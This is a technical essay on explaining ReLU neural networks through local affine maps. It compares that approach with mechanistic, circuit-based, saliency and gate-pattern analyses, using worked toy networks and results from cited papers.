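- An ontic explanation refers to things that exist. If someone says that the aether pushed a pen off a desk, the explanation has a causal sequence but fails this requirement.
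- A causal-mechanistic explanation goes step by step from cause to effect and leaves no unexplained gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten atoms" refers to real things but gives no steps.
- A falsifiable explanation, in the usual sense of the word, makes claims that evidence could prove wrong.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. To be explanatorily faithful, it must also give intermediate values that closely match the network's activations at each layer. The affine map's exact output shows only that it is behaviourally faithful, but a mechanistic explanation must be explanatorily faithful too.

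Causal abstraction, a theory that Atticus Geiger and colleagues have applied to neural networks, adds a way to test claims about intermediate steps. It treats an explanation as a simpler causal model whose variables correspond to parts of the network. For example, a researcher might claim that a network adds three numbers by first adding the first two, and that a certain group of units holds their sum. Given 1, 2 and 4, the network returns 7. The researcher then runs it on the same numbers but overwrites the group with the values it takes when the first two numbers are 5 and 3. If the claim is right, the output should change to 12. The test requires an intermediate variable in the explanation and a matching part of the network that the researcher can change.

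### ReLU Region Reasoning

Barua and colleagues call their method ReLU Region Reasoning, or Re3. For a given input, it computes A and b, which they call collapsing the network. It then multiplies each coefficient by the value of its input feature to get that feature's contribution to each class score. It uses the softmax derivatives to convert these into contributions to the probability. Finally, it averages the results over a test set to rank the input features by importance.

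The Re3 experiments used five tabular datasets. The smallest describes 150 irises by four measurements of their petals and sepals, and the largest has 253,680 health-survey records with 16 variables each. The other three contain measurements of wheat kernels, readings from mobile phone motion sensors, and 57 attributes of emails that may be spam. Three networks were trained on each of these datasets: one with a single hidden layer of 8 units, one with layers of 8 and 4, and one with layers of 16, 8 and 4. The experiments also used two collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing).

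The training data fell into 12 regions in the smallest iris network and 1,981 in the largest spam network. On MNIST, networks that took raw pixels had between 9,921 and 9,996 regions, almost one for each image tested. Barua and colleagues reduced this number by first passing the images through convolutional layers, which turn each image into 128 learned features. They treated these layers as fixed preprocessing and applied Re3 only to the later layers. The resulting map starts from the 128 features, so it doesn't show how the network computes them from the pixels.

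Re3 reproduced the networks' predictions without error, as the derivation of the map guarantees. It was also more consistent than LIME and SHAP, which rely on random sampling. Re3 ranked the inputs identically in all 50 runs with different random seeds. On the spam data, the average correlation between rankings from different runs was 0.09 for LIME and 0.51 for SHAP.

Barua and colleagues also count how many hidden units are on and off across the test inputs, and how often each unit ranks among the top contributors. In the iris network with eight hidden units, all eight could be on, but usually only one or two stood out. For one test flower, they draw the flow of signals through the network, with thicker lines for larger products of weight and input. In the network with two hidden layers, petal width feeds mainly into units 2, 3 and 8 of the first layer. These feed into unit 1 of the second,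 which raises the score for the species *virginica*. They conclude that such diagrams, together with the regions, give a "clear, step-by-step view of how the network works inside".

### Which requirements the map meets

Much depends on whether one multiplies out the formula for A. In the product W3 D2 W2 D1 W1, every layer still has its own matrix, and applying the matrices and biases one after another gives the activations of each hidden layer. Once multiplied out, A has only a coefficient for each pair of input and output. The two forms fare very differently:

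| Requirement | A and b, multiplied out | The layers kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Exact output in the region | yes | yes |
| Model-level | yes | yes |
| Falsifiable | yes | yes |
| Mechanistic in the broad sense | yes, since it comes from the weights and gates | yes |
| Ontic | debatable | yes |
| Causal steps without gaps | no | yes, taking the gates as given |
| Matches the activations of each layer | no | yes |
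| Variables correspond to the network's parts | only the inputs and outputs | yes |
| Gives the effect of changing a hidden unit | no | only while later gates stay the same |
| Shorter than the network | usually | only by the units that are off |

The map is clearly falsifiable. It predicts a definite output for every input in the region, and one wrong prediction would show that someone had miscalculated the map or its boundaries. But it predicts only outputs, so it cannot be wrong about the hidden layers.

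Whether the map is ontic is harder to decide. It is computed from the network's real weights and gates, and each coefficient is a real property of the network, the rate at which an output changes with an input. But a coefficient is a sum over many paths, and generally no single weight or unit has that value. The map counts as ontic if an explanation only has to be true of the network, but Kaplan and Craver would want to know which part of the network each coefficient corresponds to.

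The map fails the requirement of causal steps more plainly, because it goes from input to output in one step and leaves out the entire hidden part of the network. For the same reason, it isn't mechanistic in the narrow sense, and it has no intermediate variables for causal abstraction to test. For instance, the map of network A has no variable for the unit h2, so it can't be used to predict the effect of switching that unit off.

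Keeping the layers separate avoids these failures, and advocates of the map could fairly call this form mechanistic. But it is a record of the network's computation on one input, with the off units removed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call such a record the "straightforward explanation", which every neural network has. They don't consider it a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. They want explanations in terms of the features the network has learned. The map is therefore readable only without the hidden layers, since keeping them makes it about as hard to read as the network.

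The flow diagrams in Barua and colleagues' paper belong with the second form. They show named parts and the connections between them, ranked by strength, which makes them the best support for the claim to be mechanistic. With twelve hidden units, a diagram is even small enough to read at a glance. But drawing one requires only the weights and activations, not A or b. Barua and colleagues also call some units "feature detectors" and others "routers", which are filler terms in Craver's sense until someone says what the units detect and how they route it. To test whether unit 1 does what the diagram suggests, one could set it to zero for many flowers and see which predictions change. The paper's experiments compare feature rankings and count regions and neurons, but they don't include such a test.

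Barua and colleagues instead support their account of the neurons with the method's accuracy. They write that because Re3's results align perfectly with the network's classifications, its insights about individual neurons genuinely represent how the network decides. But matching the network's outputs doesn't establish how it produces them. The agreement confirms that they computed the maps correctly, and it would be just as perfect whatever roles they had assigned to the neurons. Their comparison with LIME and SHAP has the same limit. All three methods rank petal width and petal length as the most important inputs for classifying irises, but LIME and SHAP treat the network as a black box, so agreement with them can't show what happens inside it.

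### Explaining without a mechanism

Perhaps an explanation doesn't have to be mechanistic. The philosopher James Woodward argued in 2003 that explanations let us say how a system would behave if things had been different. Craver adopts this idea and adds that deeper explanations answer more of these what-if questions. The affine map gives exact answers about input changes that stay in the region, so a lender could use it to calculate how such an increase in income would change an applicant's score.

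Craver prefers explanations to phenomenal models partly because explanations reveal when a relation will break down. The region's inequalities specify exactly where the affine map stops holding, whereas Ptolemy's model includes no such limits. This strengthens the case for the affine map and makes it a good deal better than the phenomenal models in Craver's examples.

How many what-if questions the affine map covers depends on the size of its region, which Barua and colleagues tried to measure. For each unit, they divided the absolute value of its preactivation by the length of its weight vector, and they took the smallest result as the input's distance from the nearest boundary. They had rescaled each input feature to have a standard deviation of 1. In the iris network with two hidden layers, 29 of the 30 test flowers could move by 0.01 in any direction and stay in their regions, but only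 7 could move by 0.5. In the network with three hidden layers, only 2 could move by 0.5. These figures are rough because, for units beyond the first hidden layer, the formula measures distance in the previous layer's outputs, not in the inputs. Still, they suggest that many ordinary questions about a flower, such as how the network would classify it if its petals were noticeably longer, can involve inputs outside the region.

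The affine map cannot answer questions about changes to the network's parts, however small the change. In Craver's example from neuroscience, the poison tetrodotoxin stops action potentials by blocking sodium channels, and someone who understands the mechanism can explain why they stop. The corresponding questions for a neural network are what happens if an engineer removes a unit or alters a weight. The affine map has no variables for units or weights, so these questions cannot be stated in terms of it.

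Some philosophers of neuroscience, however, question whether only mechanisms explain. Chirimuuta's *Minimal models and canonical neural computations* (2014) describes work in computational neuroscience that creates difficulties for the mechanist view. One of her cases is the Gabor model, which describes a cell in the visual cortex by how strongly light at each point of the visual field affects its response. She argues that it can be used to answer what-if questions even though it does not map onto a mechanism. The model resembles a row of A for an image classifier, which also assigns a weight to each point of an image. Ross's *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience* (2014) analyses another model that explains without meeting Kaplan and Craver's test. She calls it a minimal model explanation, which accounts for what different systems have in common by showing that their differences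 don't matter. The affine map would not qualify on its own, because two networks with different hidden layers can share a map, but the map doesn't show why those differences don't affect the output.

Under Woodward's standard, the map's advocates can therefore defend it as an explanation of how the output depends on the input near a given case, without claiming that it explains the mechanism. Chu and colleagues, who offered the map as an exact and consistent interpretation, would have to give up little of their claim. Barua and colleagues would have to give up more, because they set out to show how neurons interact within the hidden layers and how features travel through them to the final decision, which are questions about a mechanism.

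## Input coefficients and the intermediate features they leave out

The local affine map describes a network's behaviour in terms of raw inputs, which people cannot always interpret. Each coefficient also sums the contributions of all active paths from an input to an output, so it does not show what the hidden layers computed.

### What a single coefficient refers to

One coefficient per input is convenient for a table with named columns. If the coefficient that links petal width to the score for *virginica* is 2, a flower with petals one unit wider scores 2 points higher, as long as it stays in the same region. A botanist knows what petal width is and can judge whether the number makes sense. The same goes for income or age in a lending model, so this objection barely applies to Sudjianto and colleagues' work on home loans.

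For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, one of the 784 coefficients for the class "sandal" might measure how the score changes if the pixel in row 14, column 9 gets brighter and the other 783 stay the same. That pixel may show part of a strap, but if the sandal moves two pixels to the left, it may show only background. Someone who arranges the coefficients as a picture may recognise a shape in them, but then the meaning comes from the shape, and the matrix doesn't list shapes. Often there is little to recognise, and the pixel weights in Chu and colleagues' own pictures could look cluttered.

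The coordinates of a token's embedding are even harder to interpret, because a single coordinate has no meaning of its own. Suppose a ReLU network takes embeddings as inputs. We can rotate every embedding x with a matrix R and replace the first weight matrix W1 with W1 R⁻¹. Since W1 R⁻¹ R x = W1 x, every preactivation and every output stays the same, but A becomes A R⁻¹. With two coordinates and a rotation of 45 degrees, the coefficients (1, 0) turn into (0.71, 0.71), so the second coordinate, which had no effect, now has as much as the first. Training may favour some axes over others, but nothing guarantees that they match anything people have a word for. This is a good reason to decode whole directions into tokens, as Golden does with singular vectors, instead of single coefficients.

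The 128 learned features in Barua and colleagues' image experiments raise a similar problem, because a coefficient for feature 57 means little until someone finds out what that feature responds to.

### Adding up the paths

The other difficulty comes from adding up the paths, and it remains even when the inputs have names. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) proves the path-sum formula and shows that biases contribute in the same way, through paths that start inside the network.

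Network A, which returns the larger of two positive inputs, has three active paths when x1 exceeds x2:

| Path | Product of weights | Contribution at (5, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| x1 to h2 to output | 1 × 1 = 1 | 5 |
| x2 to h1 to output | 1 × 1 = 1 | 3 |
| x2 to h2 to output | −1 × 1 = −1 | −3 |

The input x2 reaches the output with weight +1 through h1 and −1 through h2, so its coefficient in A is 0. This is correct for the output, which stays at 5 when x2 rises from 3 to 3.5, because h1 rises by 0.5 and h2 falls by 0.5. But the zero coefficient doesn't show that x2 changes both hidden units and that these changes cancel in the output.

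Network B has a single hidden unit, ReLU(x1), and outputs its value. For positive inputs, its map is also (1, 0) with zero bias. In network B, x2 has a coefficient of 0 because nothing connects it to the output. In network A, h1 holds x2, and switching off h2 at (5, 3) would make the output 3. If x2 were an applicant's age, an auditor who concluded from the 0 coefficient that the network ignores age would be right about network B but wrong about network A.

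Exact cancellation may be rare in trained networks, but many paths contribute to each coefficient, so they can partly cancel. In a network with two hidden layers of 100 units each, 10,000 paths connect each pixel to each class. If half of the units in each layer are on, 2,500 of these paths are active. A coefficient of 0.1 could come from a few weak paths with the same sign, or from positive paths that sum to 50 and negative paths that sum to −49.9.

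A derivative can also be zero when the input affects the output and no influences cancel. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) describes a rebuilt games console whose wiring is fully known. In the game Space Invaders, the joystick moves a cannon, yet the derivative of the screen with respect to the joystick is zero everywhere, because the cannon's position passes through a whole-number index that small changes cannot shift. With a smooth substitute for this step, the derivative for pushing right was nonzero only at the cannon.

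One remedy is to explain groups of paths separately instead of adding them all up. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) builds a separate linear model for a chosen subset of hidden units, so one input can have several explanations. For network A, the path through h1 gives (0, 1) and the paths through h2 give (1, −1), which shows both roles of x2. But a path is only a list of units, so we also need to know what the units represent. In network A, h1 is x2, and h2 is the amount by which x1 exceeds x2. This excess is an intermediate feature, a property of the input that the network represents in its hidden layer and then uses. It explains why the network returns the maximum, but the summed coefficients (1, 0) don't show it.

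### A car detector built from parts

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) is the classic example of an account that keeps intermediate features. It examines the neurons of InceptionV1, an older network trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. It uses "feature" for a direction in a layer's activations, often a single neuron. It argues that features typically correspond to something a person can name, such as a curve or a floppy ear, and that the weights between features form circuits that people can understand.

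*Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits* describes a neuron that detects cars in layer mixed4c of InceptionV1, a convolutional network. Each neuron in such a network takes input from a small patch of the previous layer and has a separate weight for each position in the patch. The car neuron uses features from earlier layers to detect windows at the top of its patch and wheels at the bottom. A reader's summary of the essay, titled *Zoom In An Introduction to Circuits*, lists the car's body as a third part.

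A row of pixel coefficients for the same neuron would show which pixels, if brightened, would raise its activation. The row for a photograph of a white van would generally differ from the row for a red sports car, and neither would have an entry for wheels. The circuit covers both photographs because the weights between the wheel detector and the car detector are the same for every input. Olah and colleagues point out that anyone who understands a circuit should also be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

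Another circuit from the essay shows how adding up paths can hide intermediate features in a trained network. Over three layers, one pathway in InceptionV1 detects left-facing dog heads and a mirrored pathway detects right-facing ones. Each pathway inhibits the other, and a later group of neurons responds to both. Multiplying through these layers would subtract the inhibition from the excitation and leave one number per pixel, which would not show that there were two opposed pathways.

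These accounts depend on evidence about what each neuron detects. For the neurons that detect curves, Olah and colleagues optimised images to activate them, collected the photographs that activated them most, drew synthetic curves, and rotated images to see which neuron responded at each orientation. *Curve Circuits* (2021) also describes artificial curve detectors, built by hand using the algorithm found in InceptionV1's weights. Across a range of sizes and orientations, they responded much like InceptionV1's own. The pixel coefficients for a collection of photographs would not have been enough to work out how to build them.

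The approach had problems from the start, and Olah and colleagues called their main claims speculative. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. In the layer after mixed4c, the network spreads its car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. Researchers have since turned to trained substitutes for whole layers, such as transcoders, to separate these meanings. The circuit diagrams are also inexact, because many of the weights in the essay combine two successive steps of the network and ignore the ReLU between them.

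### Keeping the matrices apart

A defender of the map could keep the matrices separate instead of multiplying them. In network A, the separate matrices still contain both paths from x2, so the objection about cancellation no longer applies. This doesn't settle whether they also provide the missing features.

The weights in network A seem to show what its hidden units compute. The second row of W1 is (1, −1), so h2 compares x1 with x2. This is easy to see because the inputs have names and the unit is only one step away from them. In a larger network, an entry of W2 might link unit 17 of one layer to unit 5 of the next with a weight of 0.8. We could interpret that weight only if we knew what the two units respond to. Olah and colleagues likewise report that individual weights become meaningful once we understand the features they connect. They learned about those features by studying each neuron's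 responses to many images, which is evidence that a chain of matrices for one image does not contain.

Multiplying only the layers below a unit gives the unit's own affine map. That map doesn't explain the unit's meaning, because it is also a list of coefficients on pixels, like the uninformative pictures of VGG16's neurons described earlier.

Freezing the gates creates a further problem. Once D1 is constant, we can choose any invertible matrix S and write

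W2 D1 W1 = (W2 S⁻¹)(S D1 W1).

The intermediate values on the right are mixtures of the original ones, and the output is the same. At (5, 3), for example, we could replace network A's intermediate values, x2 and x1 − x2, with x1 and x2, and give them the output weights 1 and 0. This would remove the comparison between the inputs but leave the product as (1, 0). The network has h1 and h2 as its units because a ReLU acts on each of them separately, but the frozen product contains no ReLUs, so the advocate has to refer to the original network to justify one factorisation over another.

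The unmultiplied chain therefore contains the network's own weights, except those that belong to units that are off. A network with 784 input pixels, two hidden layers of 100 units and ten output classes has 89,400 weights. If half of the units in each hidden layer are on, 42,200 remain. These weights, like the full network, are a good starting point for finding features, but finding them still takes further analysis.

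### Excitation pullbacks

In *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2026) keep one vector per class in input space and try to make it readable. They call this vector a pullback because it carries a class score back to the space of images. In a ReLU network, it is the class's row of A. They agree that these rows tend to look noisy. In their view, the noise hides coherent features the network has learned, because a hard gate counts a barely active unit fully and ignores a barely inactive one.

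The 2025 version of their paper, which dealt with ReLU networks, introduced "excitation pullbacks" to remove the noise. The network runs as usual, but in the backward calculation that produces the vector, each gate of one or zero is replaced by sigmoid(z/0.3), where z is the unit's preactivation. The gate is then close to 1 at a preactivation of 2, 0.58 at 0.1, 0.42 at −0.1, and close to 0 at −2. A path's contribution is the product of its weights and these soft gates, so strongly excited paths dominate, and a path that was blocked by a single barely inactive unit now contributes partially. As the divisor is reduced from 0.3 towards zero, the result approaches the exact map.

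Satkiewicz and colleagues tested the method on ResNet50, VGG11_BN and DenseNet121, all trained on ImageNet. They took one photograph from each of five classes, including church, garbage truck and golf ball, and computed each photograph's excitation pullback towards all five classes and "ostrich". They also changed each photograph in ten steps along the pullback towards a chosen class. This added recognisable features of that class, such as those of a golf ball. When they followed the ordinary gradient instead, the features were barely visible.

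The 2025 version proposes a path stability hypothesis to argue that the pictures reflect the network and not just the smoothing. The set of active paths for an input keeps changing during training, but the hypothesis holds that from early on these sets vary around a stable core. For the training data, this core should overlap strongly with the paths active at any later time, and a network using only the core's paths should give outputs that correlate highly with the real network's. The hypothesis also requires that soft gates can approximately recover the core. If all this is true, the network behaves much like a linear model in a huge, fixed space of paths, and the excitation pullback points roughly along that model's gradient.

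The claim has to specify "early" because, as Satkiewicz and colleagues note, such a core always exists if one waits until training is nearly over. They support the hypothesis with earlier findings, such as the finding that engineers can remove many weights from a trained network with little loss of accuracy. They did not test it by following the paths through training, and they called the work "preliminary and partly speculative". They found it harder to get good pictures from a newer set of ResNet50 weights.

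The 2026 version extends the method to other architectures under the name Semantic Pullbacks and adds measurements on 1,000 images. One metric, Infidelity, measures how badly an explanation predicts the effect of large changes to the image. On ResNet50, Semantic Pullbacks had Infidelity scores several orders of magnitude lower than those of ordinary gradients. This is better evidence than pictures, and it suggests that the soft-gated vector describes the network's behaviour over a wider neighbourhood than the exact map does. But it only concerns inputs and outputs, so it can't establish which features the hidden layers use.

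### Sanity checks for saliency maps

Convincing pictures have misled researchers before. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested saliency methods on Inception v3, a successor to InceptionV1, while replacing its trained weights with random ones, from the output layer downwards. A picture that explains what the network has learned should change as the trained weights are replaced. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through each ReLU, produced the same picture throughout. Its pictures also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using any information from a network. In a second test, on networks trained with shuffled labels, guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit.

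The plain gradient passed both tests. The gradient in a ReLU network is a row of A, so this counts in favour of the exact map by showing that its coefficients depend on what the network has learned. The result is less clear when each coefficient is multiplied by its input, as in Barua and colleagues' method. The outline of a bird then stayed visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized, because the outline came from the image itself. But the signs of the values stopped matching the original signs almost immediately.

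Adebayo and colleagues also show that an exact map can trace the edges of objects even if the network's filter is random. Their example network applies one 3 by 3 filter across an image, followed by ReLUs and a sum. The derivative at a pixel depends on the filter and on the gates in the 3 by 3 area around that pixel. In a uniform part of the image, these gates are all in the same state, so the derivative is the same everywhere. At an edge the gates differ, so the derivative changes.

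Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found in *When Explanations Lie* that most methods with modified backward rules ignore the network's later layers. Several of these methods pass back only positive contributions, so they multiply matrices with no negative entries. A long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which sends every vector in the same direction. The later layers, which decide between the classes, can then change only the scale of the picture the method produces. One method gave almost identical pictures for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" on a photograph of both animals.

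Later work has complicated the verdict on these methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the images. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed the test. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that the modified methods show which information in the input the network uses, not how much each pixel matters. These methods have also helped researchers detect when a network relies on a misleading correlation.

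Excitation pullbacks also modify the backward rule, but they keep the signs of the weights, so Sixt and colleagues' theorem about non-negative matrices does not apply. The pictures they produce also differ from class to class, unlike those of the cat and the spaniel. But the 2025 version reports no test with randomised weights, and the randomisation measure in the 2026 version changes the class, not the weights. Running Adebayo and colleagues' test on the same networks would be easy and would address the most obvious worry. Passing it would not be enough to call the method an explanation, since *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes these checks as necessary but not sufficient.

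*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) observes that many methods get better-looking pictures by replacing the network, openly or implicitly, with a smoother surrogate. Soft gates fit this description. In network A at (5, 4.9), where x1 is only just larger than x2, the preactivation of h2 is 0.1 and its soft gate is 0.58. The excitation pullback is then (0.58, 0.42), while the exact map is still (1, 0). The pullback shows that both inputs matter near the boundary, but multiplying it by the inputs gives 4.96 instead of 5. At (5, 3), both soft gates are almost fully open and the pullback is about (0.999, 0.001), so the two influences of x2 cancel almost as completely as in the exact map. Soft gates change how much each path counts, but the method still adds the paths together, so neither the pullback nor the exact map shows that one unit computes x2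 and the other computes the amount by which x1 exceeds it.

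## Why the gates are on or off

A local affine map takes the gates as given, because one has to run the network and note which units are on before filling in the formula for A and b. Chu and colleagues' algorithm runs the network on each training image to find the gate pattern, then computes a map only if the pattern is new. Sudjianto and colleagues' theorem also assumes that the gate pattern is already known.

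The queries described earlier recover the map without showing which units are on or how many units there are. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs* (Cong, Chu and colleagues, 2019) uses such queries on networks behind a web service that returns only class probabilities. Within a region, the logarithm of the ratio of two class probabilities is an affine function of the input, so each slightly altered copy of the input gives one linear equation for the difference between the two classes' coefficients. The method uses more equations than unknowns. Such a system generally has a solution only if all the copies lie in the same region, so finding a solution confirms that the coefficients are right.

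### What a fixed gate leaves out

In network A, which returns the larger of two positive inputs, x2 has a coefficient of 0 at (5, 3). But x2 also affects the gate of h2. If we raise x2 to 6, that gate turns off and the network returns 6, while the old map still gives 5:

| | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A at (5, 3) | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Network A at (5, 6) | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Gates fixed at (5, 3), input changed to (5, 6) | 6 | −1 | 5 |

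The last row shows where the error comes from. With its gate fixed at on, h2 takes the value −1, which no ReLU can output. The coefficient of 0 does not show that x2 is one of the two values compared to determine which input the network returns.

*Decoupling Gating from Linearity* (2019) describes the output of a ReLU unit as the product of a linear function and a gate, both of which use the same weights. In h2, the weights (1, −1) determine how far x1 exceeds x2 and also whether the unit passes this amount on. The paper studies networks in which each unit has a separate set of weights for its gate. Gradient descent, the usual training method, cannot adjust the gate weights, because a small change to them almost never switches a gate, so the gradient is zero.

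Experiments can test how much a trained network depends on its gates. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, and it classified 80.32% of the test images correctly. They then trained a second network of the same shape from random starting weights, but copied its gates for each image from the first network. This second network reached 79.68%. With gates from an untrained network, it reached only 67.09%. Accuracy was 72% with gates copied after 10 of 60 rounds of training, and it rose steadily with gates from later rounds.

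Lakshminarayanan and Singh conclude that almost all the information a ReLU network learns is stored in its gates. That seems too strong, since random gates gave 67% accuracy on a task where guessing gives 10%. On handwritten digits the gap was smaller, with 96.0% for random gates and 98.1% for the ordinary network. *Decoupling Gating from Linearity* claims that networks with fixed random gates often perform similarly to ReLU networks. The copied gates also came from running the first network on every image, so they depended on its trained weights. But the experiment shows that training puts useful information into the gates, and the affine map doesn't explain how the network computes that information.

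*Neural networks behave as hash encoders* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2021) classifies images using only their gate patterns. It records each image's pattern as a list of ones and zeros and classifies the image by finding the most similar lists. For five convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits, this gave accuracies between 98.6% and 99.5%. The result is less surprising given that some of the gates are in the last hidden layers, where the network has nearly finished sorting the digits. Still, anyone who starts from the complete gate pattern of such a network already has most of the information needed to identify the digit.

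### Three questions about a gate

Someone who asks why a gate is on could be asking any of these questions:

- Which inequality does the input satisfy? For h2 at (5, 3), the answer is that x1 is greater than x2.
- What does the unit detect, and how do the earlier layers compute it?
- Why did training produce a unit that detects this?

The same questions apply to a heart valve. It opens when the pressure behind it exceeds the pressure in front. A doctor who measures both pressures can say that the valve was open at that moment because the first was higher. To explain how the heart pumps, the doctor also has to say that the valve responds to a difference in pressure and that the contracting muscle creates this difference. One can understand how the heart pumps without knowing how an embryo grows valves.

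A mechanistic explanation of a ReLU network has to include what its units detect and how. If no gate ever changed, the whole network would be a single affine function, so anything it can do that a linear model can't depends on gates switching. An account that omits what switches them therefore omits what distinguishes the network from a linear model. Listing the inequalities that hold at one input isn't enough, because they can be correct without showing what the units respond to on other inputs.

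A mechanistic explanation doesn't have to cover why training produced the mechanism. Olah and colleagues describe how the network's car detector combines windows and wheels, but not why training produced a unit that does so. Most circuit accounts also leave this out, so it would be unfair to fault the affine map for the same omission.

*Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) partly explains why gates are on or off in toy tasks. In one task, the correct label depends on whether the first two coordinates of the input agree, which no linear function of those two can determine. A third coordinate also separates the two classes, with a gap of 2Δ between them, so a network can learn either a linear or a nonlinear rule whenever Δ is greater than zero. Jarvis and colleagues worked out how fast two networks with preset gates would learn the task. One had a pathway for each class and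 used the linear rule, while the other had a pathway for each of the four examples. A ReLU network with 128 hidden units closely followed whichever of the two learned faster. When Δ was below about 0.82, the network with four pathways learned faster, so the ReLU network learned a nonlinear rule even though a linear one would have worked.

In a larger task, a network had to name the properties of objects in three contexts. It developed pathways that were each on in two contexts and corrected one another's errors, rather than a separate pathway for each context. According to Jarvis and colleagues, sharing units this way reduced the error fastest.

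One can always imitate a ReLU network exactly by copying each unit's gate for each input, a shortcut that resembles the affine map. Jarvis and colleagues point this out and reject it as undesirable. They look for as few gate patterns as possible, because a short list can reveal the groups of units that work together.

### Polytope boundary features

The best defense of the affine map comes from Chu and colleagues, who try to explain why an input lies in its region as well as what the network does there. They discard the region's redundant inequalities. Each remaining inequality comes from a unit's preactivation, and they call the input's coefficients in that preactivation "polytope boundary features".

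In network A, h2 sets the boundary between the two regions, and the boundary's coefficients are (1, −1). They show that the network compares x1 with x2, which the map (1, 0) leaves out. From the map and this boundary, a reader could work out that the network returns x1 at (5, 3) because x1 is the larger input. The reply therefore succeeds for a network with one hidden layer and named inputs.

Chu and colleagues tested it on images from Fashion-MNIST. One task was to tell ankle boots from bags, and the other was to tell coats from pullovers. Each had 4,000 training images and 3,000 test images per class. The networks had 784 input pixels, hidden layers of 8 and 2 units, and two outputs. For each task they trained a plain network and a constrained one, whose weights could not be negative and were mostly pushed towards zero. They compared both with logistic regression, a standard linear classifier:

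| | Ankle boots and bags | Coats and pullovers |
|---|---|---|
| Gate patterns found, plain network | 78 | 23 |
| Gate patterns found, constrained network | 3 | 18 |
| Test accuracy, plain network | 99.9% | 86.8% |
| Test accuracy, constrained network | 99.9% | 86.7% |
| Test accuracy, logistic regression | 99.7% | 83.9% |

All four networks used only a small fraction of the 1,024 gate patterns that ten hidden units allow. On artificial two-dimensional data, where the regions can be drawn, a network with 22 hidden units produced 266 patterns without the constraints and 41 with them.

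For each network, Chu and colleagues displayed the coefficients of the affine map in the region that held the most images. The plain network's coefficients for boots and bags were easy to read, highlighting the ankle and heel of a boot and the upper left corner of a bag. For coats and pullovers, its coefficients were more detailed than those of logistic regression but cluttered. The constraints removed most of the clutter and reduced accuracy very little, leaving the collar and breast of a coat and the shoulders of a pullover.

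In the constrained networks, zeroing the pixels with the largest coefficients changed the predictions more than zeroing the same number of pixels chosen by LIME. The map also accounted for mistakes. For example, the network mistook one coat for a pullover because the coat's mosaic pattern overlapped with the pixels that counted towards pullovers.

Chu and colleagues report boundary features only for the constrained networks. In the network for boots and bags, two inequalities, each from one unit, enclose the largest region. One unit's coefficients look like a boot and the other's look like a bag, and an image is in the region if both units are on. They take this to explain why the region contains both kinds of image. Three bags lie in another region, where the unit with the boot-like coefficients is off, which fits this explanation.

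But the largest region contains 7,988 of the 8,000 training images. Both units are on for nearly every boot and nearly every bag, so their gates can't explain how the network distinguishes boots from bags. The boundary features correctly explain why a few images fall outside that region, but the network classifies the rest almost entirely through the affine map.

### Gates in deeper layers

Boundary features completely answer the question about inequalities. Whether they also show what a unit detects depends on the unit's depth. In the first hidden layer, a unit's boundary features are its weights, so they are the same for every input. A deeper unit's boundary features depend on which earlier gates are on.

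Network C shows what this means. It extends network A to return the largest of three positive inputs. Its first hidden layer has three units:

h1 = ReLU(x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h3 = ReLU(x3)

Its second hidden layer has two:

g1 = ReLU(h3)

g2 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3)

The output is g1 + g2. As in network A, h1 + h2 is the larger of x1 and x2, and g2 compares that value with x3.

At (5, 3, 2), all the gates are on. The preactivation of g2 is x2 + (x1 − x2) − x3, or x1 − x3, so its boundary features are (1, 0, −1). From these features, g2 appears to be on because x1 is greater than x3, with x2 playing no part. At (5, 6, 5.5), h2 has turned off and h1 is 6, so the preactivation of g2 is 6 − 5.5 = 0.5. The gate is still on, but its boundary features are now (0, 1, −1). The old features would give a preactivation of 5 − 5.5 = −0.5 and wrongly predict that g2 is off.

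Network A's map failed when x2 rose from 3 to 6 because it held h2's gate fixed. The explanation of g2's gate fails for the same reason, but one layer further in.

*Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) includes a drawing of an example with two inputs, three units in the first hidden layer and one in the second. The first-layer boundaries are three straight lines that divide the plane into seven regions. The second-layer unit's boundary passes through six of these regions, bending each time it crosses a line, and its six segments form a closed ring. Reading the boundary features in one region gives the equation of one segment, which is hardly enough to infer that the unit responds to whether a point is inside or outside a ring.

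Deep networks typically have such bends. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, prove that in almost every fully connected ReLU network whose neighbouring regions have different maps, a unit's boundary bends exactly where it crosses the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer. How sharply it bends depends on the weight between the two units. If enough of these boundaries cross, one can reconstruct the hidden layers from them, apart from the order and scale of the units. A collection of regions is therefore more informative than a single region, whose boundary features contain no bends.

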